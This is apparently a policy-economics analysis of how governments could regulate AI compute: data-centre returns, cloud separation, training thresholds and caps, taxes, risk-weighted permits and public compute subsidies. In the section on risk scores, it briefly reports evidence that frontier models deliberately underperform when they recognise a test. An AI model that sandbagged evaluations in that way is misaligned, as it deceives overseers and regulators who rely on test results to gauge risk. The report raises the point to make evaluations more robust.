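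Suppose a regulator lets the example data centre earn exactly its 12 per cent cost of capital. The $40 billion investment loses $8 billion of value a year over five years. In the first year the owner may collect that $8 billion plus 12 per cent of $40 billion, or $12.8 billion. The allowance then falls as the remaining value shrinks. The table also shows what happens if the regulator assumes the equipment lasts seven years when it earns money for only five. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

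| Year | Net cash without regulation | Allowed, five-year life | Collected, five-year life | Collected, seven-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 11.8 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 12.0 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| **NPV** | **+4.9** | **0.0** | **−0.5** | **−6.5** |

The owner gets exactly its required return, for a net present value of zero, only if it can collect the full allowance every year. It cannot do so in the fifth year, because customers can rent newer chips for less. It cannot make up the shortfall earlier, because the regulator holds the price down while the hardware is valuable. An error of two years in the assumed life reduces the return far more. Estimates of how long servers last differ by at least that much, so a regulator could easily make this error in good faith.

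If the allowed return exceeds the cost of capital, the owner has an incentive to build too much. Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint*, showed that a company whose profit depends on the value of its equipment will then use more equipment than it needs. If the owner in the example may earn 14 per cent on money that costs it 12 per cent, every extra $1 billion of hardware adds about $46 million to the owner's net present value, even if the chips stand idle. Tests on American electricity companies in the 1970s gave mixed results.

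Companies overbuild under rate-of-return regulation only if their customers have to pay for the surplus. Households can rarely change their electricity network, but cloud customers can often move, so a regulated cloud company would overbuild less unless it were the only supplier. Under a regime that limits frontier training, idle chips would also be dangerous, because their owner could later use them for a training run. Rate-of-return regulation therefore seems a poor choice for chips, although it may suit the parts of a data centre that last for decades, such as substations and grid connections.

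### Separating cloud computing from model development

The most drastic remedy would bar a company from owning both large data centres and frontier models. The AI Now Institute proposed this in 2023, along with separating cloud computing from chip design. It argues that cloud providers have strong reasons to favour their own models and to release them too early, and that separation would remove those incentives. Separation would also make it clearer which company is responsible for a model's safety.

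Separation can lower the return in several ways. An integrated owner can fill quiet hours with its own research, while an independent one has to find another customer. If separation cut the use of the example data centre from 70 to 66.5 per cent of capacity, revenue would fall by 5 per cent and the net present value by $2.6 billion. If lenders also saw more risk in an owner without a guaranteed tenant, and its cost of capital rose from 12 to 13 per cent, that increase alone would reduce the net present value by about another $1 billion. The project would remain viable after both changes, but with little margin for further losses.

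The larger effect of separation is on the motives for building. A separate cloud company would have no lead in AI to defend, so some construction driven only by the AI race would stop, which may be welcome. But separation would also cut off funding for developers that depend on a rich parent company. They would have to borrow on their own credit or accept less capacity, and developers with large revenues would suffer least.

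A break-up could also fail because companies can use contracts to recreate the ties that the law has removed. Microsoft never owned all of OpenAI, but its investment and exclusive supply deal gave it much of the influence of full ownership. A ban on common ownership would therefore need to cover large minority stakes, loan guarantees and profit-sharing, which now finance much of the industry.

A milder alternative is to leave the company whole but make its cloud division keep separate accounts and charge the company's own developers the same prices as outsiders. The regulator could also forbid the company to use customers' data to train its own models. The cloud division would keep its guaranteed tenant, and the company would keep most of the return. This works less well when capacity is short, because the cloud division can charge everyone the same price and still serve the company's own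 developers first. The rule should therefore cover the order in which customers receive capacity as well as the price.

### When competition among AI products helps customers

All the remedies so far act on the companies that supply computing power and models, but governments can also encourage competition among the businesses that build products with them. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) compares this approach with subsidies for compute. It analyzes a market in which one developer sells access to its AI model to two competing companies, such as makers of legal assistants. Each company prepares its own data and pays the developer to fine-tune the model on it, which improves the company's product. The developer sets its fees first, then the companies choose how much data to use, and finally they set their prices.

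More price competition makes the products cheaper, but it also makes quality less rewarding, so the companies do less fine-tuning. The balance between lower prices and lower quality depends on c_F + 2c_V, where c_F measures the cost of compute for fine-tuning and c_V the cost of preparing data. When these costs are low, companies do a lot of fine-tuning, so customers can lose more quality than when the costs are high and companies do little fine-tuning anyway.

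Solving the model with invented numbers shows the size of these effects. In the figures below, the strength of price competition doubles from 0.5 to 1 on the model's scale, with quality competition at 1 and the basic model's quality at 0. Consumer surplus is what customers gain beyond the price they pay.

| Result | Low costs (c_F = 0.1, c_V = 0.85) | High costs (c_F = 1, c_V = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
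| Fall in product price | 0.042 | 0.033 |
| Fall in product quality | 0.053 | 0.009 |
| Change in consumer surplus | −4% | +13% |
| Consumers' gain per $1 of a small compute subsidy, before the change | $1.04 | $0.74 |

Price competition helps only in the high-cost case, and the subsidy is worth its cost only in the low-cost one. Qian and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general, although the exact thresholds for the two policies differ. (One passage of policy advice in their paper reverses these conditions.) As compute for fine-tuning gets cheaper, a government may therefore need to rely less on price competition and more on subsidies. Several Chinese cities already pay such subsidies. Shenzhen, for example, covers up to half of a company's compute costs, from a yearly budget of 500 million yuan.

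In the economic model, competition on quality always helps customers, and regulators can encourage it by punishing exaggerated claims about AI products. But it lowers the profits of the companies that make those products and raises the profits of the developer whose AI model they use. Compute subsidies also always raise the developer's profits, even when they hurt those companies. Both policies could therefore strengthen a dominant developer while benefiting the public.

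This result depends on assuming a single developer. If several developers offered similar models, product makers could switch between them, and competition would force developers to pass on more of the subsidy. The model also omits data centre construction, so it cannot show whether the developer's extra profit would lead to more capacity.

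## How to limit large training runs and keep a business case

Competition rules affect who earns from computing power, but slowing the race between frontier developers requires a shared limit on capability research. That limit must also leave enough paying uses for data centres that companies keep building them. Governments could choose among four instruments.

| Instrument | What it restricts | Who pays | Which investment survives |
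|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Nothing directly, but large runs bring legal duties | Frontier developers, mostly as a fixed cost | Nearly all |
| Compute cap | The size of a training run, or the share of chips used for research | Developers, and data centre owners if rents fall | Capacity that can earn enough from customers |
| Compute permits | The total computation of all companies covered | Whoever needs more permits than it receives free | As under a cap, plus the training that developers value most |
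| Tax | Nothing directly, but each chip or computation costs more | Owners and developers, and customers through higher prices | Projects whose margin exceeds the tax |

### Thresholds that trigger duties

A compute threshold lets a developer train a model of any size but adds duties above a certain amount of computation. The EU sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. California sets it at 10²⁶ and places its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same cutoff New York uses.

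The rules also differ in which computation counts. The EU includes all the computation that improves a model before release, such as fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends counting only the main training run, so that regulators do not have to measure again after every round of fine-tuning. But this gives developers a reason to move computation from the main run to later stages.

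*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, argues that thresholds spare universities and start-ups the paperwork because only rich companies can afford very large runs. It treats a threshold as a way to select models for closer examination, since computation is only a rough guide to danger. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that few companies can train above 10²⁶ FLOP, and that they do so only once or twice a year. It suggests making access to the newest chips conditional on accepting oversight, which would give developers a commercial reason to take part.

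David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued the opposite on 30 November. He said a proposed American threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs would burden smaller developers and could give the best-funded ones an edge, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Leading models use roughly 10²⁷ FLOPs.

Which argument is right depends on the figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million. If that buys 10²⁷ FLOP, a run of 10²⁶ costs about $50 million and a run of 10²⁵ about $5 million. Suppose each developer trains one large model a year and spends $2 million a year, an invented figure, on tests, audits and reports. Compliance then adds 0.4 per cent to the training bill at 10²⁷, 4 per cent at 10²⁶ and 40 per cent at 10²⁵. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein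 and Bedi, 2026) cites an estimate that companies in the EU spend up to $35,000 a year on compliance, but the estimate leaves out certification and other requirements.

A revenue test removes most of the burden on small firms, since $2 million is at most 0.4 per cent of revenue for a company above the $500 million threshold. However, it exempts a well-funded start-up that has a dangerous model and no sales. A test based on yearly spending on compute would cover that company.

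Thresholds hardly affect investment in data centres, but they do little to slow a race, except by giving regulators the information they need for stronger measures. They may also miss some of the danger. A paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that AI systems' abilities depend increasingly on the software around a model and the computing power used to run it, so a threshold based only on training can quickly go out of date.

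### Caps on training

A cap bans training runs above a set size, while a threshold only makes them more expensive. In a treaty draft from 2023, Andrea Miotti and a co-author proposed banning any AI system that takes more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop, and regulating those above 10²¹. The parties would review the ban every year, and an international agency could lift it given compelling evidence that people can build more capable systems safely. The draft has no provision for the owners of existing data centres.

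*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a later and much more detailed draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods. It also bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and it sets a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who check that the developer uses only approved methods. The agreement's technical body could allow exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

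The ban would start at about a thousandth of the computation now used to train leading models, a level that between 50 and 100 models had already passed by mid-2025, so it would end frontier training rather than slow it. Anyone could still own up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, without monitoring. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and each has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. Together, the 16 chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

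Other proposals, including two published this year by the AI Futures Project, cap the share of computing power that goes into capability research. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) suggests that developers might have to spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on outside customers and 25 per cent on safety work whose results they publish, leaving at most 5 per cent for everything else. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example in which capability research falls from 64 to 19 per cent of a developer's compute and customers' share rises from 19 to 51 per cent. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a stricter limit of 15 per cent on capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

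A simple calculation gives about the same delay. If a developer's total compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, 15 per cent of its compute will equal 64 per cent of today's total in just over twelve months. A limit on the share therefore has to tighten repeatedly to keep slowing research. The limit still gives developers a reason to build, because a developer that wants 15 more chips for research must add 100 and find other uses for 85. This favours companies that already have many customers.

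Governments are not close to adopting any of these limits. In September, President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that America must stay ahead of China. Hsiao (2026) reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that the executive who had proposed a slowdown conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable.

### What a cap does to existing data centres

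Under MIRI's draft, large data centres stay where they are and remain privately owned, and their owners may keep running existing models under monitoring. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues mention that the US government would have to pay compensation if it seized property for this purpose.

Even without a seizure, owners could lose money because chips released from research would compete for customers. In Larsen and Dean's example, the compute available to customers becomes 2.7 times as large. If a 1 per cent fall in price makes customers buy 1 per cent more, the rental price has to fall by 63 per cent before they use all the compute. If they buy 2 per cent more, the price has to fall by 39 per cent. The example data centre's net present value turns negative after a fall of only about 10 per cent, so companies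 would no longer start projects of this kind.

Existing sites would keep running, because their owners have already paid for them. The example data centre has revenue of $18 billion in its first year and running costs of $2 billion, so its owner would lose money by closing it unless the rent fell by more than 89 per cent. Construction could resume once demand caught up, which would take about 17 months if demand at any given price doubled every year. Demand would probably grow more slowly under MIRI's cap, since customers would be paying for models that had largely stopped improving.

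These figures overstate the fall in rents across the whole market, because many cloud customers do no capability research and have nothing to release. A regime could reduce the shock by tightening the cap in steps over a year or two, but developers would race harder in the meantime.

### Whether to fix a quantity or a price

A cap fixes the amount of training and lets its cost vary, whereas a tax fixes the cost and lets the amount vary. A regulator who knew exactly what training was worth to developers, and how much harm it did, could get the same result with either. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out which is better when the regulator has to guess:

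advantage of a tax over a cap = σ²(c − b) / 2c²

Here, σ² measures the uncertainty about what training is worth to developers, c is how quickly the value of an extra unit falls as they train more, and b is how quickly the harm from an extra unit rises. The tax is better if c is larger than b, and the cap is better if b is larger.

Suppose a regulator expects the hundredth unit of training to be worth $10 million and to do $10 million of harm. It can cap training at 100 units or tax it at $10 million per unit. Each unit turns out to be worth $2 million more than expected, and each extra unit is worth $100,000 less than the one before. Developers do 120 units of training under the tax and 100 under the cap. The table shows how much society loses compared with the ideal amount of training.

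| Rise in harm with each extra unit | Ideal amount | Loss under the cap | Loss under the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 116.7 units | $16.7 million | $0.7 million |
| $500,000 | 103.3 units | $3.3 million | $83.3 million |

The cap does more damage when harm rises slowly, because it blocks valuable training, but the tax does far more damage when harm rises steeply, because it lets through the extra 20 units.

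Stavins (1996) showed that uncertainty favours a cap over a tax when the harm from an activity and its value tend to rise together. This seems likely in AI, because training becomes much more valuable when models can do AI research themselves, which is also when it may become much more dangerous. Under a tax, developers would expand their training at that point, while a cap would prevent them from doing so. Without such a link, uncertainty about the harm favours neither instrument, because a regulator who misjudges the harm will set both wrong by the same amount.

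The claim that danger rises steeply beyond some level of capability is a weaker argument for caps, because nobody knows where that level is, and averaging over the possibilities makes the expected harm rise more gradually. A cap still looks better than a tax for frontier training. A tax is more suitable for inference, because harms such as pollution and ordinary misuse grow roughly in line with use.

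### Taxes on chips, electricity and computation

Bornstein and Bedi's survey of possible charges includes a tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres' electricity. Based on Epoch AI's estimates of power use, this would cost the example data centre about $330 million a year and reduce its net present value from $4.9 billion to $3.7 billion, so the company would still build it. Bornstein and Bedi object that the tax charges clean and dirty power at the same rate and encourages companies to move abroad, though a global tax would avoid the second problem.

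A tax on chips reduces the value of the investment more because the company pays it before earning anything. About two-thirds of the $40 billion goes on computing hardware, so a 10 per cent tax costs $2.7 billion and reduces the net present value to $2.2 billion. A tax only on new purchases also benefits companies that already have chips, because they pay nothing on those chips and can charge more as construction slows.

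Neither tax distinguishes racing from serving customers. A tax on training would, but it would have to be very high to discourage a developer that hopes to lead the industry. A 50 per cent tax on a $500 million run costs $250 million, which is worth paying if the run raises the developer's chance of winning a $1 trillion position by more than 0.025 percentage points. Bornstein and Bedi also see promise in a "token tax" on the output that AI companies sell to users. That tax would be counterproductive for slowing a race, because it would make serving customers less profitable and leave research untaxed.

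They also suggest a deposit that a developer gets back with interest if its model causes no safety problems within a set period. If a company with a 12 per cent cost of capital deposits $500 million for two years and earns 5 per cent interest, the deposit costs it about $60 million in today's money. That is little compared with the $500 million it would lose if its model caused a safety problem. The risk of that loss is a reasonable incentive to prevent moderate accidents, but $500 million is tiny compared with the harm from a catastrophe.

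### Risk-weighted permits for training

Permits fix the total amount of computation, as a cap does, but let companies trade their shares. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, February 2026) proposes such a system for training runs that a regulator considers high-stakes. Independent evaluations would determine each developer's risk multiplier, which sets how many permits it needs per unit of computation. Developers with better safeguards would need fewer. Random audits and rising penalties would deter cheating.

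Suppose there are 100 permits and two developers each want to use 60 units of computing power. The safer developer has a multiplier of 0.8 and needs 48 permits, while the riskier one has a multiplier of 1.2 and needs 72. Together they need 120 permits, so the price rises until they want only 100. At any permit price, the riskier developer pays 1.5 times as much per unit of computing power (1.2 / 0.8).

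The price depends on how developers respond to higher costs. If each uses one unit less for every $1 million that the permits for a unit cost, the permit price p, in millions of dollars, solves this equation:

0.8 × (60 − 0.8p) + 1.2 × (60 − 1.2p) = 100

The answer is about $9.6 million per permit.

| | Safer developer | Riskier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Permits needed per unit | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Cost per unit | $7.7 million | $11.5 million |
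| Units used | 52.3 | 48.5 |
| Permits used | 41.8 | 58.2 |
| Total cost | $402 million | $559 million |

The riskier developer has a strong incentive to improve its safeguards. But if it also earned a multiplier of 0.8, the two companies would need only 96 permits for all 120 units they want. The permit price would fall to zero, and both would train as much as if there were no limit. This is acceptable if the safeguards reduce risk by as much as the multipliers imply. However, neither developer would gain from further improvement, and capability research would return to its unrestricted pace.

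The EU's carbon market had a similar problem. It began in 2005 with too many permits, and the price crashed. Regulators then tightened the cap, and Christoph reports that the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47 per cent. A regulator of AI could cancel permits as multipliers improve or set a minimum price. At a minimum of $5 million per permit, two developers with multipliers of 0.8 would use 112 units between them rather than 120. With a minimum price, developers would also know that safety work will still save them money in later years. But it would raise the cost of training even when permits are plentiful, which would burden developers with little cash the most.

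### Allowances for inference

Bornstein and Bedi's proposal, from January 2026, covers only inference, because they fear that a limit on all computation would damage research. They want to reduce pollution and give small, efficient companies something to sell. Each company above a certain size receives free allowances every year according to this formula:

A = O × B × C

O is the company's output, measured in FLOP. B is a benchmark for energy use per FLOP. C is an assistance factor, normally 1, which a regulator could lower for companies that break the rules or abuse a monopoly. If a company uses E units of energy per FLOP, its allowances, A, cover A/E FLOP.

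Suppose a company's output is 100 units, the benchmark is 0.9 and the assistance factor is 1. The company receives 90 allowances. If it needs one allowance per unit of output, it has to buy ten more. If it needs only 0.75 per unit, it uses 75 and can sell the other 15.

Bornstein and Bedi then prove that companies use less computation under their system. They assume that a company chooses its FLOP, x, to maximise −x⁻ᵏ − ax, where the first term represents the model's errors, k is how quickly errors fall as x grows, and a is the cost of each FLOP. Without allowances, the company chooses:

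x = (k/a)^(1/(k + 1))

If each FLOP also uses up an allowance that the company could have sold for b, it chooses:

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k + 1))

This is always smaller. If k is 1 and the allowance costs as much as the computation itself, use falls by 29 per cent.

The proof depends on a fixed allowance price above zero. In a real market, a generous regulator could issue so many allowances that the price fell to zero, and companies would then use as much as before. The proof also covers only one year, so companies cannot save allowances for later. It holds each company's efficiency constant, although the purpose of the system is to improve efficiency.

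In the proof, the number of free allowances is fixed in advance, so it doesn't affect x. Under the formula, however, companies that compute more receive more allowances. If this year's output determines next year's allocation, the less efficient company uses one allowance for an extra unit and gets 0.9 of an allowance back a year later, so it pays only about a tenth of the intended charge. The efficient company gets back more than it used and profits from computing more. The formula also doesn't cap total computation, since the number of allowances grows with output.

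The system exempts training, which gives owners a reason to move chips from customers to research. This would be a more basic problem for a regime meant to slow a race. The system's efficiency incentives could still be useful alongside a separate limit on training.

### Hoarding, newcomers and free permits

A large developer could buy permits it does not need so that rivals cannot use them. At the price in the two-developer example, 20 permits cost about $190 million, which is little for a company with billions of dollars in profit to protect. Such a company can often outbid a newcomer because it has more to lose, as with scarce data centre sites. Bornstein and Bedi's proposal would let companies save unused allowances for later years, which would make hoarding easier.

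Limiting how many permits each company may hold is the obvious remedy, but it can work badly when there are few companies. If neither developer in the example may hold more than 50 of the 100 permits, the riskier one can train only 41.7 units. The safer one needs 48 permits for all 60 units it wants, so two permits remain unsold and the price falls to zero, which removes the financial reward for safety. This would be less likely with six developers. Regulators would also have to count linked companies together, or Microsoft and OpenAI could each hold the maximum.

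Permits could instead expire after a year, but developers might then train models they do not need just to use up their permits. The regulator could prevent this by buying back unused permits at a discount. Companies that overestimated their needs would recover part of what they paid, but hoarding permits would still lose them money every year.

Reserving permits for newcomers guarantees them some, but setting aside 10 of the 100 permits would raise the price for the two existing developers by half, to $14.4 million. The reserve could also speed up the race by adding another frontier developer. It therefore makes more sense to reserve permits for companies that train specialised scientific or medical models.

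The regulator also has to decide whether to sell the permits or give them away. In the example, they are worth about $960 million in total. If the regulator gives them to developers in proportion to past compute use, those developers receive that value, and newcomers have to buy permits from them. Developers that expect this can train more beforehand to increase their share. An auction treats newcomers and established companies alike, and the government can spend the proceeds on inspections or public compute.

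The usual argument for free permits is that companies facing a large bill will move to countries without a permit scheme. Many carbon markets hand out free permits for this reason, and Bornstein and Bedi follow their example. A global regime would have less need for free permits, unless important countries stayed outside it. A reasonable compromise would be to give away most permits at first, based on companies' use before the scheme was announced, and to auction a larger share each year. This would help companies that had invested under the old rules without giving them a permanent advantage.

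### When the risk scores are wrong

A risk-weighted system works only if its multipliers are accurate. If evaluators mistakenly give the riskier developer in the example a multiplier of 0.8, both companies can train as much as they want, and their total under the correct multipliers is 120, a fifth above the limit. Developers would also push for low multipliers, because this mistake would save the riskier developer about $186 million even if the permit price stayed at $9.6 million.

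Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, shows how a regulator might score a model by multiplying its training compute, autonomy and reach. The method is based on the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier loans. Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry. A model that can act freely would still score close to zero if its developer kept it isolated, so Mehta sets a minimum reach value for very capable models.

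A regulator should score models for permits on a fixed scale rather than against the rest of the industry. If scores were relative, they would stay the same even if every developer's models became twice as autonomous and the danger increased.

Test results can also mislead. Mehta cites evidence that frontier models sometimes perform worse on purpose when they recognise a test. The proposal therefore also counts how thoroughly experts have tested a model, and gives more weight to testers who are independent or have full access. In Mehta's illustrative weights, an hour of testing with only ordinary outside access counts one-fifth as much as an hour with full access.

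A regulator could apply the same idea to multipliers by starting every developer at the highest one and lowering it only after thorough independent tests. Mistakes would then tend to make the system too strict rather than too lax. But newcomers would pay the most until someone had tested their models, even if those models were safe.

### When better algorithms weaken the limit

Better algorithms let developers train more capable models each year under a fixed limit on computation. Estimates of how quickly algorithms improve vary widely. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year. Scher and colleagues use a factor of three per year. A December 2025 analysis by the MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests that the compute needed to catch up with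 an existing model may fall sixtyfold in a year. The table shows how much a developer could gain under an unchanged cap, expressed as an equivalent increase in compute.

| Yearly improvement | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2.5 | 6.3 | 16 |
| 3 times | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 60 times | 60 | 3,600 | 216,000 |

To hold capability steady, a cap has to fall as fast as algorithms improve. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop to about 10²² after four years if algorithms improved threefold a year, or after little more than one year if they improved sixtyfold. Sixteen H100 chips, the most anyone could own without monitoring, can do a 10²² FLOP run in about a week. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban some research on algorithms, a step they admit is normally a bad idea.

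Their concern is justified, but the highest figure probably overstates the problem. Catching up with an existing model is easier than building the first one, and a strict cap would slow the discovery of better algorithms because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Consumer hardware could also become a problem. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes a proposal to consider tradable permits for consumer chips, or to redesign them so they cannot train AI, if production approaches twice its current level.

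Thresholds that trigger duties may need to rise over time, unlike caps on training runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* expects its threshold to rise so that it continues to cover only a few frontier systems. A regime with both a threshold and a cap would then raise the threshold as ordinary models grew and lower the cap as smaller runs became dangerous. If the two met, the threshold would serve no purpose, and the regime would need another way to choose which models to examine.

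Several proposals let officials revise the limits. In Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an international agency can lower its cap to compensate for better algorithms. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) recommends regular reviews by an expert panel, with a tighter limit when a model uses less compute to match the previous best on a broad set of tests. In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both the United States and China agree to keep it.

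Revising the limit keeps it effective but makes investment riskier. A developer that buys chips for a permitted training run may find a year later that the run is illegal. The regime can reduce this risk by announcing a schedule, such as a cap that falls by two-thirds each year unless tests show slower progress. It can also sell permits for only one year at a time. It should let a run finish if it was legal when it began, except in an emergency. Lenders can plan for a limit that falls at a known rate, but they will charge more if officials can cut it by any amount at any meeting.

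## How to pay for computing power that the market does not supply

Companies will not build all the computing power that a regime might want. Scientists and safety researchers often cannot afford to rent it at market prices, and the regime's levies and limits will make some useful projects unprofitable. Governments can respond with public compute, meaning computing power that they own, fund or buy for users they select. They can also help private owners with money, permits, land or electricity.

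### Whether the money adds anything

A construction subsidy is worth paying only if it leads to capacity that would not otherwise exist. Without special rules, the example data centre has a net present value of +$4.9 billion. The company would build it anyway, so a $2 billion grant adds no capacity. With a 15 per cent levy on net cash, the net present value falls to −$1.9 billion and the company does not build. The same grant then raises the net present value to about +$0.1 billion, and the company builds the $40 billion site. Cutting the levy to about 10.5 per cent would have the same effect on this project, but it would also benefit every other owner.

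Officials rarely know a project's net present value, and a company that wants a grant has reason to understate it. If ten data centres receive $2 billion each and only three would not have been built otherwise, each extra data centre costs taxpayers $6.7 billion. Asking companies to bid the smallest grant they would accept reduces spending, but the lowest bidder may well be a company that would have built anyway.

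Large companies are the least likely to need subsidies. In *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy*, Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues (2019) studied British grants for investment in poorer areas. Raising the maximum subsidy by 10 percentage points increased manufacturing employment by about 10 per cent, but the whole effect came from small firms, while large firms accepted the grants without expanding. Factories differ from data centres, but the largest cloud providers have even more reasons to build without help, including that they want to keep customers and stay ahead in AI.

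The timing of a decision sometimes suggests whether an incentive led to extra investment. Britain has designated five AI Growth Zones, where data centres get faster grid connections and cheaper electricity. In September 2025, ministers announced one in the North East and said it could attract up to £20 billion. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) reports that ten large data centres there had received planning permission six months earlier and that no others were planned. EuropeanPowell advised on the campaign group's report that uncovered this. However, data centres with planning permission still need electricity, and the government expects the zones to bring power up to five years sooner, according to Mondaq's *AI Growth Zones in the UK to Promote AI Data Centre Investment*. The zone may therefore have led to some extra investment, although much less than the announcement implied.

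Whether a subsidy adds computing power also depends on whose capacity is counted. If a British subsidy moves a data centre from Ireland to Britain, Britain gains capacity but the world total stays the same. Britain may still value the move because it wants secure computing power for its health service and armed forces, but a global regime should not count it as extra investment.

### Who pays if the capacity stays empty

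Governments have at least five ways to pay for computing power, and they divide the risk differently.

| Method | Who bears the risk of empty capacity | Whether the money reaches dominant suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned machines | The state | Chip suppliers yes, cloud providers no |
| Vouchers for rented capacity | The cloud provider | Yes, unless only smaller providers qualify |
| Tax relief | The owner | Yes, in proportion to what they build |
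| Loan guarantees | The state, once the borrower cannot pay | Chip suppliers yes, but smaller owners gain most |
| Advance purchase commitments | The state, for the share it has promised to buy | Depends on who may bid |

*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compares public compute schemes in several countries. It warns that state-owned AI computers can entrench monopolies if the government does nothing else to change the market. Most of the budget for a public computer goes to chip suppliers, the most concentrated part of the market.

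Vouchers may simply subsidise the established cloud companies. At $10 per chip-hour, $1 billion of vouchers rents about 16,000 chips for a year if each is used 70 per cent of the time. When capacity is short, those chips come from other customers, who face higher rents. Vouchers can still be useful, because moving chips from a marketing department to a cancer laboratory has value even if the total number of chips stays the same. Vouchers lead to new construction only if providers expect the scheme to last for years.

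Tax relief is simple, but it goes to everyone who qualifies. A credit worth 10 per cent of the cost of hardware would give the example data centre $2.7 billion, more than the $1.9 billion shortfall that stops the project under the 15 per cent levy. If two-thirds of the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft goes on hardware, the same credit would cost nearly $50 billion a year for those four companies alone, mostly for projects they would build anyway. A loss-making developer would gain nothing unless the government paid the credit in cash.

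A loan guarantee lowers the return that lenders require. Lenders to Anthropic's chip project charged 2.75 percentage points less when Broadcom protected them. If a state guarantee lowered the cost of capital in the example by the same amount, the project's net present value after the levy would rise from −$1.9 billion to +$0.6 billion. A guarantee tempts politicians because it costs nothing at first, but the state takes on an expected loss. If it guarantees $30 billion of debt, the chance of default is one in ten, and selling the used chips would recover half the money, the expected loss is $1.5 billion.

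With an advance purchase commitment, the state promises to buy capacity before anyone has built it. Suppose net cash is equally likely to be 25 per cent above or below the forecast, and the state promises to make up any shortfall on 40 per cent of the site. The state pays nothing if rents rise and about $3.8 billion, after the levy, if they fall. The promise is therefore worth about $1.9 billion to the owner on average, just enough for the project to go ahead despite the levy. The state could instead agree to rent that share at the forecast price whatever happens. The owner would then earn no more on average than without a commitment, but its lenders would have the assurance of a reliable tenant.

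Vaccines offer the best-known precedent. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes how donors promised $1.5 billion towards pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Companies developed three vaccines, and more than 150 million children received one. Two of the vaccines were already late in development, so the promise mainly encouraged companies to build enough production capacity, which is also the aim in computing. Unlike vaccines, however, computing hardware loses half its value in four years.

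Purchase commitments seem the most suitable of the five methods for a regime. The state pays nothing if nobody builds, and it can require new capacity, name the users and exclude dominant suppliers. Loan guarantees are a reasonable second choice for smaller owners, who pay the most to borrow. But neither should go to developers racing to build the most capable model, because subsidizing them can increase the danger.

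### What public programmes have bought

Existing programmes are tiny compared with private investment. The third column of the table shows how long Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together take to spend as much as each programme, at their 2026 rate of about $2 billion a day.

| Programme | Budget | Equivalent private spending | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR operations centre, United States | $35 million over five years | 25 minutes | about 5,000 H100 chips' worth, supplied by partners |
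| EuroHPC, European Union | about €7 billion, 2021–27 | 4 days | shared supercomputers and "AI factories" |
| AI gigafactories, European Union | €30 billion hoped for | 17 days | up to seven sites |
| IndiaAI | about $1.2 billion over five years, for the whole AI programme | 14 hours | about 38,000 chips by late 2025 |
| Shenzhen, China | 500 million yuan a year | 50 minutes | pays up to half of a company's compute costs |

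The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers time on government supercomputers and on computing capacity that companies donate. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that it began as a pilot in January 2024 and reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. The $35 million pays for a permanent operations centre, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced in September. NSF counts more than 800 projects and more than 25 private partners. One result is KnotGym, a simulated environment from Cornell University that researchers used to show that AI models untie simple knots well but struggle with complex ones (NSF, *NAIRR at 2 years*).

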